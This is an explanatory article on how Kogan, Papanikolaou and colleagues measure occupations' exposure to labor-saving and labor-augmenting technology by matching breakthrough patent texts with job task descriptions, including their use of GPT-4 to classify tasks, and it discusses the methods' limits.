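# How Kogan, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller Measure Occupations' Exposure to New Technology from Patent Texts

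## Background: routine tasks, patent texts and the breakthrough indicator

New machines and software change some jobs a great deal and others hardly at all, and the changes come in waves. To study how technology affects employment and pay, economists need to know which workers a new technology reaches, and when. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) address this question for the United States in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, a working paper revised in November 2025. They compare the wording of each year's most important patents with official descriptions of each occupation's tasks. The closer the resemblance, the higher the occupation's exposure that year, though exposure does not measure whether its workers gain or lose.

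### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Labor economists often treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, each of which a person or a machine might do. A new technology seldom takes over a whole job. For example, software can check a loan applicant's credit record while a clerk still talks to the applicant.

The descriptions come from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), the US government's catalogue of over 13,000 jobs. A typical entry states in a few sentences what the worker does. *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, quotes from the entry for a loan interviewer, who "calls or writes to credit bureaus, employers, and personal references" to check an applicant's credit. In the late 1990s the Department of Labor replaced the DOT with O*NET, an online database with fewer and broader occupations.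 O*NET also lists tasks, and adds ratings of the skills, abilities and preparation each occupation requires. Kogan and colleagues use the older, richer DOT texts but group them by O*NET occupation code.

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used DOT data in 2003 to work out which tasks computers could take over. Their answer was routine tasks: those a worker can do by following explicit rules, so that a programmer could in principle write the rules down for a machine. Such tasks can be mental as well as manual, bookkeeping as much as repetitive assembly. Later papers, among them one by Daron Acemoglu and Autor in 2011, turned the idea into a score for each occupation, its routine-task intensity. The version that Autor and David Dorn published in 2013 is the easiest to write down:

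routine-task intensity = log(routine input) − log(manual input) − log(abstract input)

Each input measures how much the occupation called for that kind of task in 1980. Clerks score high and managers low.

The routine-task score has done well at explaining which occupations shrank in the late twentieth century, but its formula doesn't refer to any technology or to any date after 1980. In Kogan and colleagues' model, a worker's exposure to labor-replacing technology is the share of the worker's pay that comes from routine tasks, multiplied by how much the technology for those tasks has improved. The score is a proxy for only the first factor. It identifies jobs that a machine could take over, but it would be the same no matter how much new office software appeared in a given year.

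Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, used patents as evidence about real inventions. For each technology (industrial robots, software and AI), Webb selected the relevant patents and extracted verb-object pairs from their titles and from descriptions of occupations' tasks. For example, the task of diagnosing a patient's condition yields "diagnose, condition". An occupation scores high if many of the selected patents have pairs similar to those from its tasks. (Kogan and colleagues say Webb also used the patents' abstracts, but the pairs come from the titles.) According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, Webb drew 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents for AI alone. For robots and software, where the outcome was already known, Webb found that highly exposed occupations had lost employment and wages.

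Webb gives each occupation one score per technology, and the scores are not tied to a year. Kogan and colleagues call the analysis "largely cross-sectional", meaning that it compares occupations with each other and does not follow one occupation through time. It also covers only the three technologies Webb chose, which excludes, for example, a knitting machine patented in 1883.

### Scoring a patent by its neighbors in time

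Every patent has a filing date and a grant date, so in principle patents can supply the missing timing. But most patents matter very little, and a raw count would give an improved lamp cover the same weight as the telephone. Kogan and colleagues take their solution from *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* by Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2021). Dimitris Papanikolaou co-wrote both papers.

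Researchers usually measure a patent's importance by counting the later patents that cite it. But the US patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947, and Bell's telephone patent of 1876 has its first recorded citation in 1956. Even after 1947 the counts are coarse, with a median of three citations in ten years, and they depend on what inventors and examiners choose to cite. Kelly and colleagues found that a patent on a way of swinging on a swing, granted to a five-year-old, had 11 citations by 2018, some from patents on DNA-binding proteins. Another measure is how much a company's share price moves when it receives a patent. This gives a value in dollars, but only for listed companies and only from the 1920s on. It also measures private profit, and a patent that adds little to technology can still be worth a lot to its owner because it keeps competitors out.

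Kelly and colleagues use only the text of over nine million patents from 1840 to 2010. They look for patents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones.

The calculation first gives each word in a patent a TF-IDF weight, which is high for a word that is frequent in that document and rare in the others. The standard version of this weight counts documents over the whole archive, so it would undervalue new terms that later became common. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an alternating-current motor, for example, was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", but because tens of thousands of later patents repeated it, the phrase would add almost nothing to the patent's score. Kelly and colleagues therefore count only the patents granted up to the date of the patent being weighted. When they compare two patents, they use the weights from the date of the earlier one for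 both.

Each patent is now a long list of weights, one for each word. The similarity of two patents is the cosine similarity of their lists, which measures how nearly the lists point in the same direction. It is 1 if the patents use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Most pairs of patents are unrelated. Kelly and colleagues set every similarity below 0.05 to zero, which left 93.4 percent of the pairs with a similarity of zero.

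A patent's backward similarity is the sum of its similarities to all patents filed in the five years before it, so a low figure means the patent is novel. Its forward similarity is the sum of its similarities to all patents filed in the years after it (ten years in the main version), and a high figure means that others moved in the same direction. The indicator is meant to identify patents with low backward and high forward similarity, such as Elias Howe's sewing-machine patent of 1846. No patent from the preceding five years has a similarity of 0.5 or more with Howe's, while sixteen from the following five years do, all for improvements to the sewing machine.

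In the form that Kogan and colleagues give, the score is

q = log(forward similarity) − log(backward similarity)

Suppose a patent has a forward similarity of 30 and a backward similarity of 10. Its score is log 30 − log 10 = log 3, or about 1.10. A second patent with forward and backward similarities of 30 scores 0. Later patents resemble both equally, but the second is more similar to earlier patents. Like the second patent, a 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system resembles many earlier patents as well as many later ones, because it belongs to a mainstream technology.

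Scores from different years are not yet comparable, because the number of patents grows over time, which inflates forward sums relative to backward ones, and because technical language drifts. Kelly and colleagues therefore subtract from each score the average for its year. If the average in the first patent's year were 0.40, that patent's adjusted score would be 0.70. They then pool all years and call the top 10 percent breakthrough patents.

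Kelly and colleagues define the score as the ratio of forward to backward similarity, while Kogan and colleagues define it as the logarithm of that ratio. The choice doesn't affect how patents rank within a single year, but it can affect how they rank across years, because subtracting each year's average ratio is not the same as subtracting its average logarithm. Patents near the 10 percent cutoff may therefore count as breakthroughs under one definition but not the other.

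The year adjustment also has a drawback. It rests on the assumption that shifts in language and in the volume of patenting affect all patents of a year alike. After the subtraction every year has the same average, so a year can have many breakthroughs only if it has many patents or an unusually large share of patents far above that average. A year in which nearly every patent was better than usual would look ordinary. Even so, the resulting series has three waves that a historian would recognize, from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onward.

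### How well the score picks out important patents

Kelly and colleagues first tried the score on about 250 historically significant patents, which they compiled from online sources. They ranked each one against all other patents, with 1 as the top rank. The table shows the average rank of the famous patents by the score and by citation count.

| Method of ranking | Text score | Citations |
|---|---|---|
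| All years together, no adjustment | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Year averages removed | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Only against patents of the same year | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The comparison favors citations in one respect, because they had the whole period to accumulate while the text score covered only the next ten years. But most of the text score's lead disappears once year averages are removed. The score's main advantage is that it makes nineteenth-century patents comparable with modern ones.

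An average of 0.78 is also well below the 0.90 cutoff for a breakthrough, and much of the list would not qualify. With year averages removed, the laser ranks at 0.87, xerography at 0.58, Frank Whittle's jet engine at 0.31 and dynamite at 0.09. Morse code is at 0.03, and Louis Pasteur's two patents on pasteurization and brewing are at 0.26 and 0.18. The breakthrough label is therefore likely to be right on average but wrong about many individual inventions.

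The other checks use larger samples. Among patents with the same technology class, owner and year, a score at the 90th percentile rather than the median is associated with 1.5 more citations over ten years, compared with a median of three citations. The same difference in score predicts 20 to 25 percent more citations in later years, even after Kelly and colleagues account for the citations the patent already has, so the text contains information that appears in citations only later. The link with stock-market value is statistically significant but tiny, at 0.23 to 0.47 percent.

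The productivity results matter more for a study of workers, because an unused patent cannot change anyone's job. After the Second World War, a one-standard-deviation rise in the yearly number of breakthroughs per person was followed, with some delay, by productivity growth about half a percentage point a year faster. Across manufacturing industries from 1987, a one-standard-deviation rise was followed by growth 1 to 1.2 points a year faster over the next five years. An index that Kelly and colleagues built in the same way from citations had no significant relation to industry productivity.

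The indicator's creators ran all of these tests themselves. Outside evidence is more mixed, and most of it concerns the measure of similarity between two patents, on which the rest of the indicator depends. TF-IDF matches words, so it misses similarities expressed in different words. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, compared it with newer methods that represent meaning with neural networks. One test used patent interferences, cases in which the patent office decided that separate applicants had come up with the same invention. The methods had to find 322 such pairs among 96,580. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TF-IDF scored 0.45 and the two best neural methods scored 0.64 and 0.65. In a second test, people judged which of two pairs of historical patents was more alike, and TF-IDF matched their judgments much less closely than the best alternative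 did (0.35 against 0.62).

The choice of method can reverse a historical finding. American patents have grown less alike since the nineteenth century, by about 1.5 standard deviations, according to the neural measure that Ganguli and colleagues prefer, but more alike by about the same amount according to TF-IDF.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to the breakthrough score, because Ganguli and colleagues tested ordinary TF-IDF on the legal claims of patents, whereas Kelly and colleagues use their backward-looking variant on the full text. The reversed two-century trend is probably the lesser worry, because the score never compares patents more than ten years apart and the year adjustment removes drift that affects all patents equally. The poor performance on identical inventions is harder to dismiss. If the method misses later patents that describe the same idea in different words,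 it will understate the influence of the patent that introduced it.

*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) compares two measures of patent importance, the Kelly index and an index built from neural representations of text, for patents filed from 1990 to 2019. The neural index is more strongly associated with later citations, but the Kelly index dominates for market value, where its coefficient falls only from 1.054 to 1.002 when the neural index is added to the same regression.

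It may not be possible to settle which method is best. In *Natural Language Processing and Innovation Research*, Bergeaud, Jaffe and Papanikolaou (2025) point out that there is no agreed standard for how similar two related but different patents are, and that similarity scores come without standard errors. On 1,000 patents from 2018, they found a rank correlation of only 0.27 between TF-IDF and the neural method that Ganguli and colleagues favor. This caution comes partly from one of the breakthrough score's creators, Papanikolaou.

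Kelly and colleagues name further weaknesses. Badly scanned old patents look less similar to all other patents. When companies suddenly start to patent more in one field, as they did in software, they produce many similar patents in a row, and the early ones look influential whether or not they were. Subtracting a year's average over all fields does not correct for a boom in one of them. This is a concern for research on jobs because software patenting boomed during the period for which economists most want to know how computers affected office work.

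Nobody can compute a patent's forward similarity until the later patents exist, so a patent filed in 2000 has no ten-year score before 2010. The score also misses inventions that catch on only after the window ends. In their current version, Kogan and colleagues use a five-year window, which halves the wait but misses more of the slow-starting inventions. Their exposure data nonetheless end in 2007.

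## The first version, 2019 to 2022: one exposure index for each occupation since 1850

The breakthrough indicator identifies important patents but not whose work they affect. Kogan and colleagues added that information in a series of drafts that began in December 2019, by comparing the text of every US patent since 1836 with the tasks of each occupation. For each year from 1850 on, they added up each occupation's similarities to that year's breakthrough patents to get a single exposure index.

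### From two texts to one similarity score

The method compares a patent's abstract, claims and full description of the invention with all the DOT task descriptions that fall under one O*NET code. According to the appendix to their February 2022 version, Kogan and colleagues first clean both texts by deleting numbers, punctuation and 1,337 words with little content, including patent boilerplate such as "claim" and "invention". They keep only the nouns and verbs among the remaining words and reduce them to a basic form, so that "machines" becomes "machine".

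Kogan and colleagues use word embeddings to compare patents with job descriptions, because the two kinds of text use different words for the same things. Counting shared words works well enough between two patents, which have much the same legal and technical vocabulary, but it would rate nearly every patent as unrelated to nearly every job. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The embeddings come from GloVe, a public collection that Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014. They counted how often words occur near each other in 42 billion words of web text, and used the counts to estimate a list of 300 numbers for each of 1.9 million words.

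A whole document also becomes a list of 300 numbers, the weighted combination of the embeddings of its words. The weight of each word is its TF-IDF weight:

weight = (word's share of the document) × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

Kogan and colleagues calculate the second factor separately for patents and for occupations, so a word that is common in patents but rare in job descriptions loses weight only in the patents. Their exposure index, unlike the breakthrough indicator, uses the standard version of the weight, which undervalues new terms that later became common.

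The last step is to compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. For example, one document might contain only the words "dog" and "cat", and another only "puppy" and "kitten". Counting each of the four words gives (1, 1, 0, 0) for the first document and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the second, and their similarity is 0 because they share no words. With embeddings, the similarity is about 0.81, because the lists for "dog" and "puppy" are close to each other, as are those for "cat" and "kitten".

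### From similarity scores to a yearly index

Like the importance scores, raw similarities from different years are not comparable, so Kogan and colleagues subtract each year's average similarity. They then set the lowest 80 percent of patent–occupation pairs to zero, on the assumption that most inventions have nothing to do with most jobs, and rescale the rest:

adjusted similarity = (similarity − 80th percentile) ÷ (maximum − 80th percentile)

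Suppose the 80th percentile is 0.10 and the maximum is 0.50. A pair at 0.30 becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5, and a pair at 0.18 becomes 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 0.2. A pair at 0.05 is below the 80th percentile, so it becomes 0.

The index for an occupation in a given year is

exposure = (sum of adjusted similarities to that year's breakthrough patents) ÷ (US population)

If the three pairs above were an occupation's matches with the only three breakthroughs of the year, their scores would sum to 0.7. In a country of 100 million people, the occupation's exposure would be 0.007 per million. Dividing by population keeps the index from rising merely because a larger country has more inventors. Because the index adds the scores, five loose matches of 0.2 count as much as two close ones of 0.5.

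Because the adjustment removes each year's average similarity, the index changes over time mainly with the number of breakthroughs. If inventions in general became more similar to people's work in a given year, the index would not show it.

Kogan and colleagues also slightly changed the selection of breakthroughs. They compare a patent's importance score with the average for its technology class in that year, not just with the average for all patents. This reduces the distortion from patenting booms in a single field, but it also makes patents look ordinary when their whole field is unusually inventive.

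### Which jobs the patents match

Many of the matches are unsurprising. For a knitting machine patented in 1883, the closest occupation is operators of textile knitting and weaving machines, followed by sewing machine operators and hand sewers. A metal vehicle wheel from 1922 matches car mechanics best. A 1999 patent for managing financial accounts matches financial managers, credit analysts and loan interviewers. The search can also start from an occupation. The patent closest to loan interviewers is an "automatic business and financial transaction processing system", and the one closest to railroad conductors is an automatic train control system.

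The index can be checked more strictly against the history of window glass. The cylinder machine, a breakthrough patent of the early 1900s, replaced skilled glass blowers. According to a 1934 study by the economist Harry Jerome, many plants that made glass by hand had closed by 1905 and the wages of blowers and gatherers had fallen by 40 percent. The index ranks the occupation that includes glass blowers among those closest to the patent. It also ranks glaziers there, although they install glass rather than make it, so the method evidently picks up shared subject matter as well as shared work. Kogan and colleagues chose all these examples themselves, and they don't estimate how often the matches are wrong.

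The occupation with the highest average exposure since 1850 is "inspectors, testers, sorters, samplers, and weighers", followed closely by other factory jobs. Inspectors may rank first partly because many kinds of patents describe testing and measuring. The five least exposed occupations are mental health counselors, dancers, funeral attendants, judges and clergy. Between 1980 and 2002, the most exposed occupations were in the middle of the wage range, which fits earlier research on the decline of middle-wage jobs.

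Like the series of breakthroughs, the index has three waves. Its waves run from 1870 to 1890, from 1910 to 1930 and from 1970 on. In the first two, occupations with a lot of manual work were the most exposed. After 1970, exposure shifted toward cognitive occupations, especially routine ones such as bookkeeping, and by the end of the period these were almost as exposed as manual occupations. Jobs that consist mainly of dealing with people had low exposure throughout.

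### Exposure and later employment

The exposure index uses no employment data, so employment can serve as an independent test. Kogan and colleagues took each occupation's share of non-farm employment in the censuses from 1850 to 2010 and compared its later growth with its exposure. For each additional standard deviation of exposure, an occupation's share fell by an extra 0.41 percent a year over the next ten years and 0.70 percent a year over the next twenty, or about 13 percent over the full twenty years. (The annual figures are from the paper's text. Its table has 0.43 and 0.75.)

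The relation between exposure and employment growth is fairly steady over time. Over twenty years, it is negative for every starting census except 1860 and 1940, and statistically significant for seven of them. It is strongest during the waves of innovation. More exposed occupations grow more slowly on average, but exposure is of very little help in predicting the growth of any particular occupation, because it explains only about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth between occupations over ten years and 4 percent over twenty.

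In *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, the August 2022 revision of the same working paper, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) start the employment test only in 1910, because they compare occupations within the same industry and census industry codes before then are unreliable. They also restrict the test to men, because women's employment changed so much over the century for other reasons. The estimated losses are larger, at 0.53 to 0.56 percent a year over ten years and 0.93 to 1.05 percent over twenty.

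For 1980 to 2012, the December 2021 paper tests whether the exposure index adds information to older measures of routine-task intensity and of how easily a job can move abroad, and to Webb's scores for robots and software. The coefficient of exposure on employment is −0.79 without the other measures and between −0.74 and −0.87 with them, so the index does add information. Routine-task intensity has no significant relation to employment in these tests. Webb's robot score has a significant relation even when all the other measures are included, so it must contain information that the exposure index lacks. That is plausible, since Webb selected robot patents specifically and the index pools all technologies.

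Kogan and colleagues also checked how well patent texts could predict job losses at all. They grouped related words into topics and kept the 500 most important ones in breakthrough patents. For the years 1985 to 2018, they calculated each occupation's exposure to each topic and tested the topics one by one against employment. They then combined the topics that significantly predicted a decline into one factor. The paper gives this factor's correlation with the exposure index as 73 percent in the body and 75 percent in a footnote. The factor predicts an employment decline of 1.25 percent a year, and the index, which is built without employment data, predicts 1.12 percent.

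They conclude from this that the index mainly captures technology that displaces labor. Some of the correlation arises because both measures use the same patents and job descriptions and both divide by population. But this shared construction can't explain all of it, because a second factor, built in the same way to predict employment gains, has a correlation of −11 percent with the index. The check covers only recent decades, so it provides no evidence about the nineteenth century.

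### Lost word order and anachronistic job descriptions

Averaging embeddings discards word order. "Machine replaces operator" and "operator replaces machine" have the same nouns and verb, so they get the same list of numbers. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that order matters much less once only nouns and verbs remain. Their argument is reasonable for identifying a patent's subject, but less so for identifying its effect on workers. Averaging also merges all of an occupation's tasks into one text, so the index does not show whether a patent relates to one task or all of them.

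A larger problem for the long-run results is that the DOT task descriptions date from 1991 and are mostly identical to those of 1977. Kogan and colleagues explain that they chose this edition because their main analysis concerns workers after 1980. The choice makes sense for that period, but it means comparing patents from 1850 with what people in an occupation did about 130 years later, after many of the inventions had already changed the job.

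The method can match a technology to the workers who operate it rather than those it threatens. For example, the knitting machine's closest match is the operators of knitting and weaving machines, whose job exists because of such machines, but the machine threatened people who knitted by hand. The embeddings are also anachronistic, because GloVe derives word meanings from modern web text.

### The 2025 version with language models

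In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the two-century measure to deal with these problems. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the original index. The team used a large language model to summarize each patent's main innovation. A second model, with web search, listed each census occupation's tasks for every decade from 1850 to 2010, about fourteen tasks each time. The team compared patents and tasks using newer embeddings from OpenAI, which represent whole passages rather than single words.

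A task counts as exposed to a patent if their similarity is in the top 5 percent. The task's exposure is the share of all patents in the following ten or twenty years that pass this threshold. This share reflects the direction of innovation but not the amount, whereas the older index rises with the number of breakthroughs.

For each occupation, Liu and colleagues calculate the mean exposure of its tasks and how concentrated that exposure is in a few of them. Suppose one occupation has four tasks with an exposure of 6 percent each, and another has one task at 24 percent and three at zero. Both have a mean of 6 percent, but only workers in the second can move their time to unexposed tasks.

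With concentration held constant, employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade in occupations whose mean exposure was one standard deviation higher. With mean exposure held constant, it grew 6 to 7 points more in occupations whose concentration was one standard deviation higher. The concentration result is less secure because it shrinks sharply once Liu and colleagues control for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation initially involved.

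The newer index's estimates for 1880 to 1920 are not distinguishable from zero, while the older index showed significant losses for the censuses of 1880, 1910 and 1920. Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that technology in this period may have helped workers more, that immigration and better transport also changed employment, and that the census often gave factory jobs different codes from the craft jobs they replaced. The two versions differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which is closer to the truth. At the least, the claim that exposed occupations have declined ever since the 1850s is weaker than it looked in 2021.

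The other difference is in cognitive tasks, whose exposure was associated with employment gains from 1910 to 1970 but with losses from 1960 to 2020. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with losses in both periods, and exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear relation to employment. Interpersonal tasks rose from almost nothing to only about 5 percent of the total by 2010, according to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, a summary of the research.

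Liu and colleagues checked the new task lists for 1940, 1980 and 2010 against official descriptions. The lists were much closer to the description of the right occupation than to that of a randomly chosen one. But they can't be checked this way for the nineteenth century, when the lists matter most, because the earliest DOT dates from 1939. The new measure also still produces some odd matches, such as linking a cotton-picking spindle to textile weavers, who work with cotton but do not pick it.

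### Replacement or assistance

The reversal for cognitive tasks points to a problem that better text matching does not solve. A high similarity means that a patent and a job are about the same thing, but the invention may either do the work in the worker's place or be a tool that makes the worker more productive.

Kogan and colleagues give an example of each. The patent closest to loan interviewers and clerks describes loan processing as "a labor-intensive business" and offers a cheaper way to screen applications, which is the clerks' job. One of the patents closest to database administrators is for a database system that can update and retrieve data quickly, which probably makes the administrators' work more efficient. Both patents raise the exposure of the matching occupation.

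In 2021 Kogan and colleagues used employment data to estimate whether exposure to technology raises or lowers employment, rather than assuming either. This method gives only an average effect. Suppose four occupations are equally exposed, and technology reduces employment by 2 percent in three of them and raises it by 2 percent in the fourth. The average is a loss of 1 percent, which is correct for the group but wrong for the fourth occupation. The average from one period can also mislead about the next if the mix of technologies changes, as it seems to have done for cognitive work.

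Kogan and colleagues changed their interpretation of the measure between July and August 2022. In the July abstract of *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (first version 2019), they wrote that the measure "primarily identifies labor-saving innovations". In the August abstract, they wrote that it appears to capture a combination of these and "technologies that may require skills that incumbent workers lack". The matching steps in August were the same as in December 2021, so only the interpretation had changed.

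The August reading fits the glass industry better. The cylinder machine replaced the blowers, but it also needed skilled operators, whose skills the blowers lacked. A technology can increase the demand for skilled labor and still harm the skilled workers already in the trade. This reading also makes the index harder to interpret, because a high value can mean that a machine does the work, that the work needs different people, or that the same people do it better. In 2023 Kogan and colleagues replaced the single index with two, one for routine tasks and one for non-routine tasks.

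## The current version, from 2023: separate measures for labor-saving and labor-augmenting technology

To distinguish inventions that do a job from inventions that help with it, Kogan and colleagues now split each occupation's tasks into two texts, one for routine tasks and one for non-routine tasks. They compare each text with patents, which gives every occupation two exposure figures instead of one. Labor-saving exposure measures how closely important patents resemble the routine tasks, where Kogan and colleagues assume that technology replaces labor. Labor-augmenting exposure measures how closely they resemble the non-routine tasks, where technology is assumed to make labor more productive.

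Kogan and colleagues introduced the two separate measures sometime between August 2022, the date of the last single-index version, and November 2023. The 2023 abstract reports results for both measures, and the November 2025 revision keeps them. No journal seems to have published the paper. NBER still lists it as a working paper, and Papanikolaou's home page does not include it among recent publications.

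### Why cheaper capital can raise or lower pay

Kogan and colleagues model a new technology as a fall in the price of capital, which for them includes software and production methods as well as machines. Each type of capital serves a particular task. When that capital gets cheaper, firms use more of it and less labor for each unit of the task, which reduces the demand for labor. But the task also costs less to perform, so firms want more of it, which increases the demand for labor. Pay for the task falls if the first effect is larger and rises otherwise.

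In the model, two numbers decide the outcome:

effect on pay for a task = (ψ − ν) × a positive number

Here ν measures how easily capital replaces labor in the task, and ψ measures how strongly demand for the task responds to its cost. Kogan and colleagues estimate ψ at 1.2, and ν at 1.7 for routine tasks and 0.9 for non-routine ones. Suppose cheaper capital cuts the cost of a task by 2 percent while pay stays the same. Firms then want 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 percent more of the task. If the task is routine, they need 1.7 × 2 = 3.4 percent less labor per unit of the task, so demand for labor falls by about 1 percent. If it is non-routine, they need 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 percent less labor per unit, so demand for labor rises by about 0.6 percent.

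These estimates come from fitting the model to the paper's own results on workers. They show that the theory can fit those results, but they aren't independent evidence that routine tasks have a high ν. In the model, "routine" and "non-routine" are only labels for tasks with a high and a low ν. Kogan and colleagues assume that these labels match real tasks, based on earlier research on routine work, in which a programmed machine can do a routine task alone but can only be a tool in a non-routine one.

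### Sorting 90,000 sentences with GPT-4

The DOT descriptions contain about 90,000 sentences, and Kogan and colleagues treat each one as a task. They asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, whether each task was mainly routine, mainly non-routine or a mix of both, and asked for a one-sentence reason. Their prompt included the usual definition of a routine task as one that follows explicit rules and that programmed machines can perform.

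The description of computer programmers, which Kogan and colleagues show in their slides, illustrates why the sorting has to happen within occupations. Programmers enter code into a computer, which fits the definition of a routine task well, but they also confer with other departments about what a program should do, which doesn't fit it at all.

GPT-4 classed 62 percent of the sentences as routine, 15 percent as non-routine and 22 percent as mixed. Kogan and colleagues count the mixed sentences as non-routine, so about three-fifths of the sentences on the non-routine side are partly routine by GPT-4's classification. Labor-augmenting exposure therefore includes some inventions for work that a machine could partly take over.

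To check the classification, they calculated the share of each occupation's tasks classed as routine and compared it with a routine-task index built from O*NET ratings using Acemoglu and Autor's method. The correlation is 0.81, which is high for two measures with such different origins. However, the check compares whole occupations, and the older index already distinguished routine occupations from non-routine ones. The new measure also depends on which tasks within each occupation are classed as routine. GPT-4 could get the routine share of programmers' tasks right but class the wrong tasks as routine, and this correlation would not reveal the error.

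Kogan and colleagues also tried dividing the tasks by the experience they require, reasoning that tasks which take long to learn usually involve judgment and are therefore harder to automate. GPT-4 estimated how much preparation a typical worker needs to become proficient at each task. It put 61 percent of the tasks at under three months, 25 percent at three months to a year, 13 percent at one to five years, and almost none above that. Tasks that take three months or more count as high-skill, which is a low threshold. An occupation's share of high-skill tasks correlates at 0.85 with its O*NET job zone, a rating from 1 to 5 of the preparation the job requires.

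About 81 percent of the routine tasks are also low-skill, and about 70 percent of the non-routine tasks are also high-skill. These figures imply that the two divisions agree on roughly 77 percent of tasks, compared with about 53 percent expected by chance. Kogan and colleagues use the routine division for their main results and the experience division as a check.

### The exposure formula

The text matching and the rescaling of scores work as they did for the single index, except that each patent now gets one similarity score for an occupation's routine tasks and another for its non-routine tasks. For workers in a given occupation, industry and year, the two measures are

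labor-saving exposure = routine share × log(1 + sum of routine similarity scores)

labor-augmenting exposure = (1 − routine share) × log(1 + sum of non-routine similarity scores)

Each sum covers the breakthrough patents issued that year to firms in the workers' industry.

Suppose 60 percent of an occupation's tasks are routine, and firms in the industry receive three breakthrough patents, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for the routine tasks. The scores sum to 0.7, and labor-saving exposure is 0.6 × log 1.7, or about 0.32. If the sum doubled to 1.4, exposure would rise by only about 65 percent, to 0.6 × log 2.4, or about 0.53. If the original three patents scored 0.1, 0 and 0.3 for the non-routine tasks, labor-augmenting exposure would be 0.4 × log 1.4, or about 0.13.

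Kogan and colleagues take the logarithm because patents are unevenly spread. Just under half the combinations of occupation and industry have no breakthrough patents in a given year, and without the logarithm the few with a great many would dominate the results. Adding 1 ensures that a combination with no patents gets an exposure of 0. The distribution is still skewed: among the workers in the paper's earnings data, the median exposure is 0.23 and the 95th percentile is 2.92.

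The model requires the share of a worker's pay that comes from routine tasks, but no data exist on pay by task, so the formula uses the share of tasks instead. Every sentence in the occupation's description counts equally, so an activity that fills most of the working day has the same weight as one done once a month.

The current version measures exposure for each occupation–industry cell, meaning all workers in one occupation within one industry. For example, bookkeepers in banks and bookkeepers in hospitals have the same routine share and the same similarity to any given patent, but their exposures differ because firms in the two industries receive different patents. The single index would have given both groups the same figure.

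The job descriptions and the routine share are fixed, so the two measures change over time only as the patents change. Kogan and colleagues date each patent by its year of issue, which for breakthrough patents is typically three years after the application. They no longer divide by the US population, which they did when calculating the earlier single index. This change matters little for their main tests, which compare workers within the same year.

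Labor-saving exposure is highest for occupations in the middle of the wage range, while labor-augmenting exposure rises steadily with wages. Manual occupations are generally more exposed to labor-saving technology, and occupations that mainly involve dealing with people are more exposed to labor-augmenting technology. Cognitive occupations are about equally exposed to both, although their labor-saving exposure from electronics and information technology has grown. Some of this pattern comes from the formula, which multiplies labor-augmenting exposure by the non-routine share of a job's tasks. Because well-paid jobs tend to have few routine tasks, labor-augmenting exposure would tend to rise with wages even if patents resembled all jobs equally.

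The two measures are also closely related. When averaged by industry, they have a correlation of about 0.8, presumably because an industry with many breakthroughs scores high on both. To separate their effects, Kogan and colleagues rely mainly on differences between occupations within an industry.

### Examples of labor-saving and labor-augmenting patents

The paper lists patents that closely match one or both halves of a job. The table shows six of them.

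| Invention | Labor-saving for | Labor-augmenting for |
|---|---|---|
| Processing of medical savings account transactions | Insurance claims clerks | – |
| Automated payment for parking | Parking lot attendants | – |
| Estimation of construction costs | – | Architects |
| Air-to-ground communication | – | Radio operators |
| Amplification (copying) of DNA | Medical laboratory technicians | Biochemists |
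| Automated loan processing | Loan officers | Loan officers |

The DNA patent best illustrates the benefit of separate measures. Of all occupations, biochemists have the non-routine tasks most similar to the patent, while laboratory technologists and technicians have the most similar routine tasks. The patent therefore counts as labor-augmenting for biochemists and labor-saving for the technologists and technicians, whereas the single index would have raised the exposure of both groups. One occupation can also be exposed to both kinds of technology. For example, a method for training neural networks is closer to the non-routine tasks of computer programmers, and a system that installs software automatically matches their routine tasks.

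The example of order clerks is less convincing. Kogan and colleagues attribute a surge in the clerks' labor-saving exposure during the 1990s to e-commerce, and one of the patents they cite is for determining the "behavioral profile of a computer user". The patent may well be connected to the rise of online shopping, but it is hard to see which of a clerk's tasks it performs.

### Problems with the split

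The label depends on whether the patent resembles routine or non-routine tasks, not on whether the technology helps workers or replaces them. Software that estimates construction costs might help architects compare designs, or it might do estimating work that a firm used to pay them for. The measure treats it as labor-augmenting either way, because it resembles architects' non-routine tasks. Likewise, an instrument that helped a technician carry out a routine test more accurately would count as labor-saving.

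Kogan and colleagues accept that the appropriateness of their assumption is "ultimately an empirical question", and they test it against employment. The test is reasonable, but like the employment estimates for the single index, it gives only an average effect, so it can't show how many individual labels are wrong.

An earlier version of the paper used a more direct method for AI. According to Kellogg Insight's *when new tech arrives who wins who loses*, the researchers used ChatGPT to sort tasks into those AI could do by itself and those that would still need substantial help from people. This method classifies tasks by what AI can do, regardless of whether they are routine. But it relies on ChatGPT's assessment of AI's abilities rather than on real inventions, and the 2025 revision leaves it out.

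Some patents match both halves of a job, as the loan-processing system does for loan officers. The paper's other examples include a spelling and grammar checker for typists and an automatic ticket system for ushers and ticket takers. Kogan and colleagues concede that the overall effect of such inventions isn't obvious. The formula adds each of these patents to both exposures, so the problem with the single index remains for these workers.

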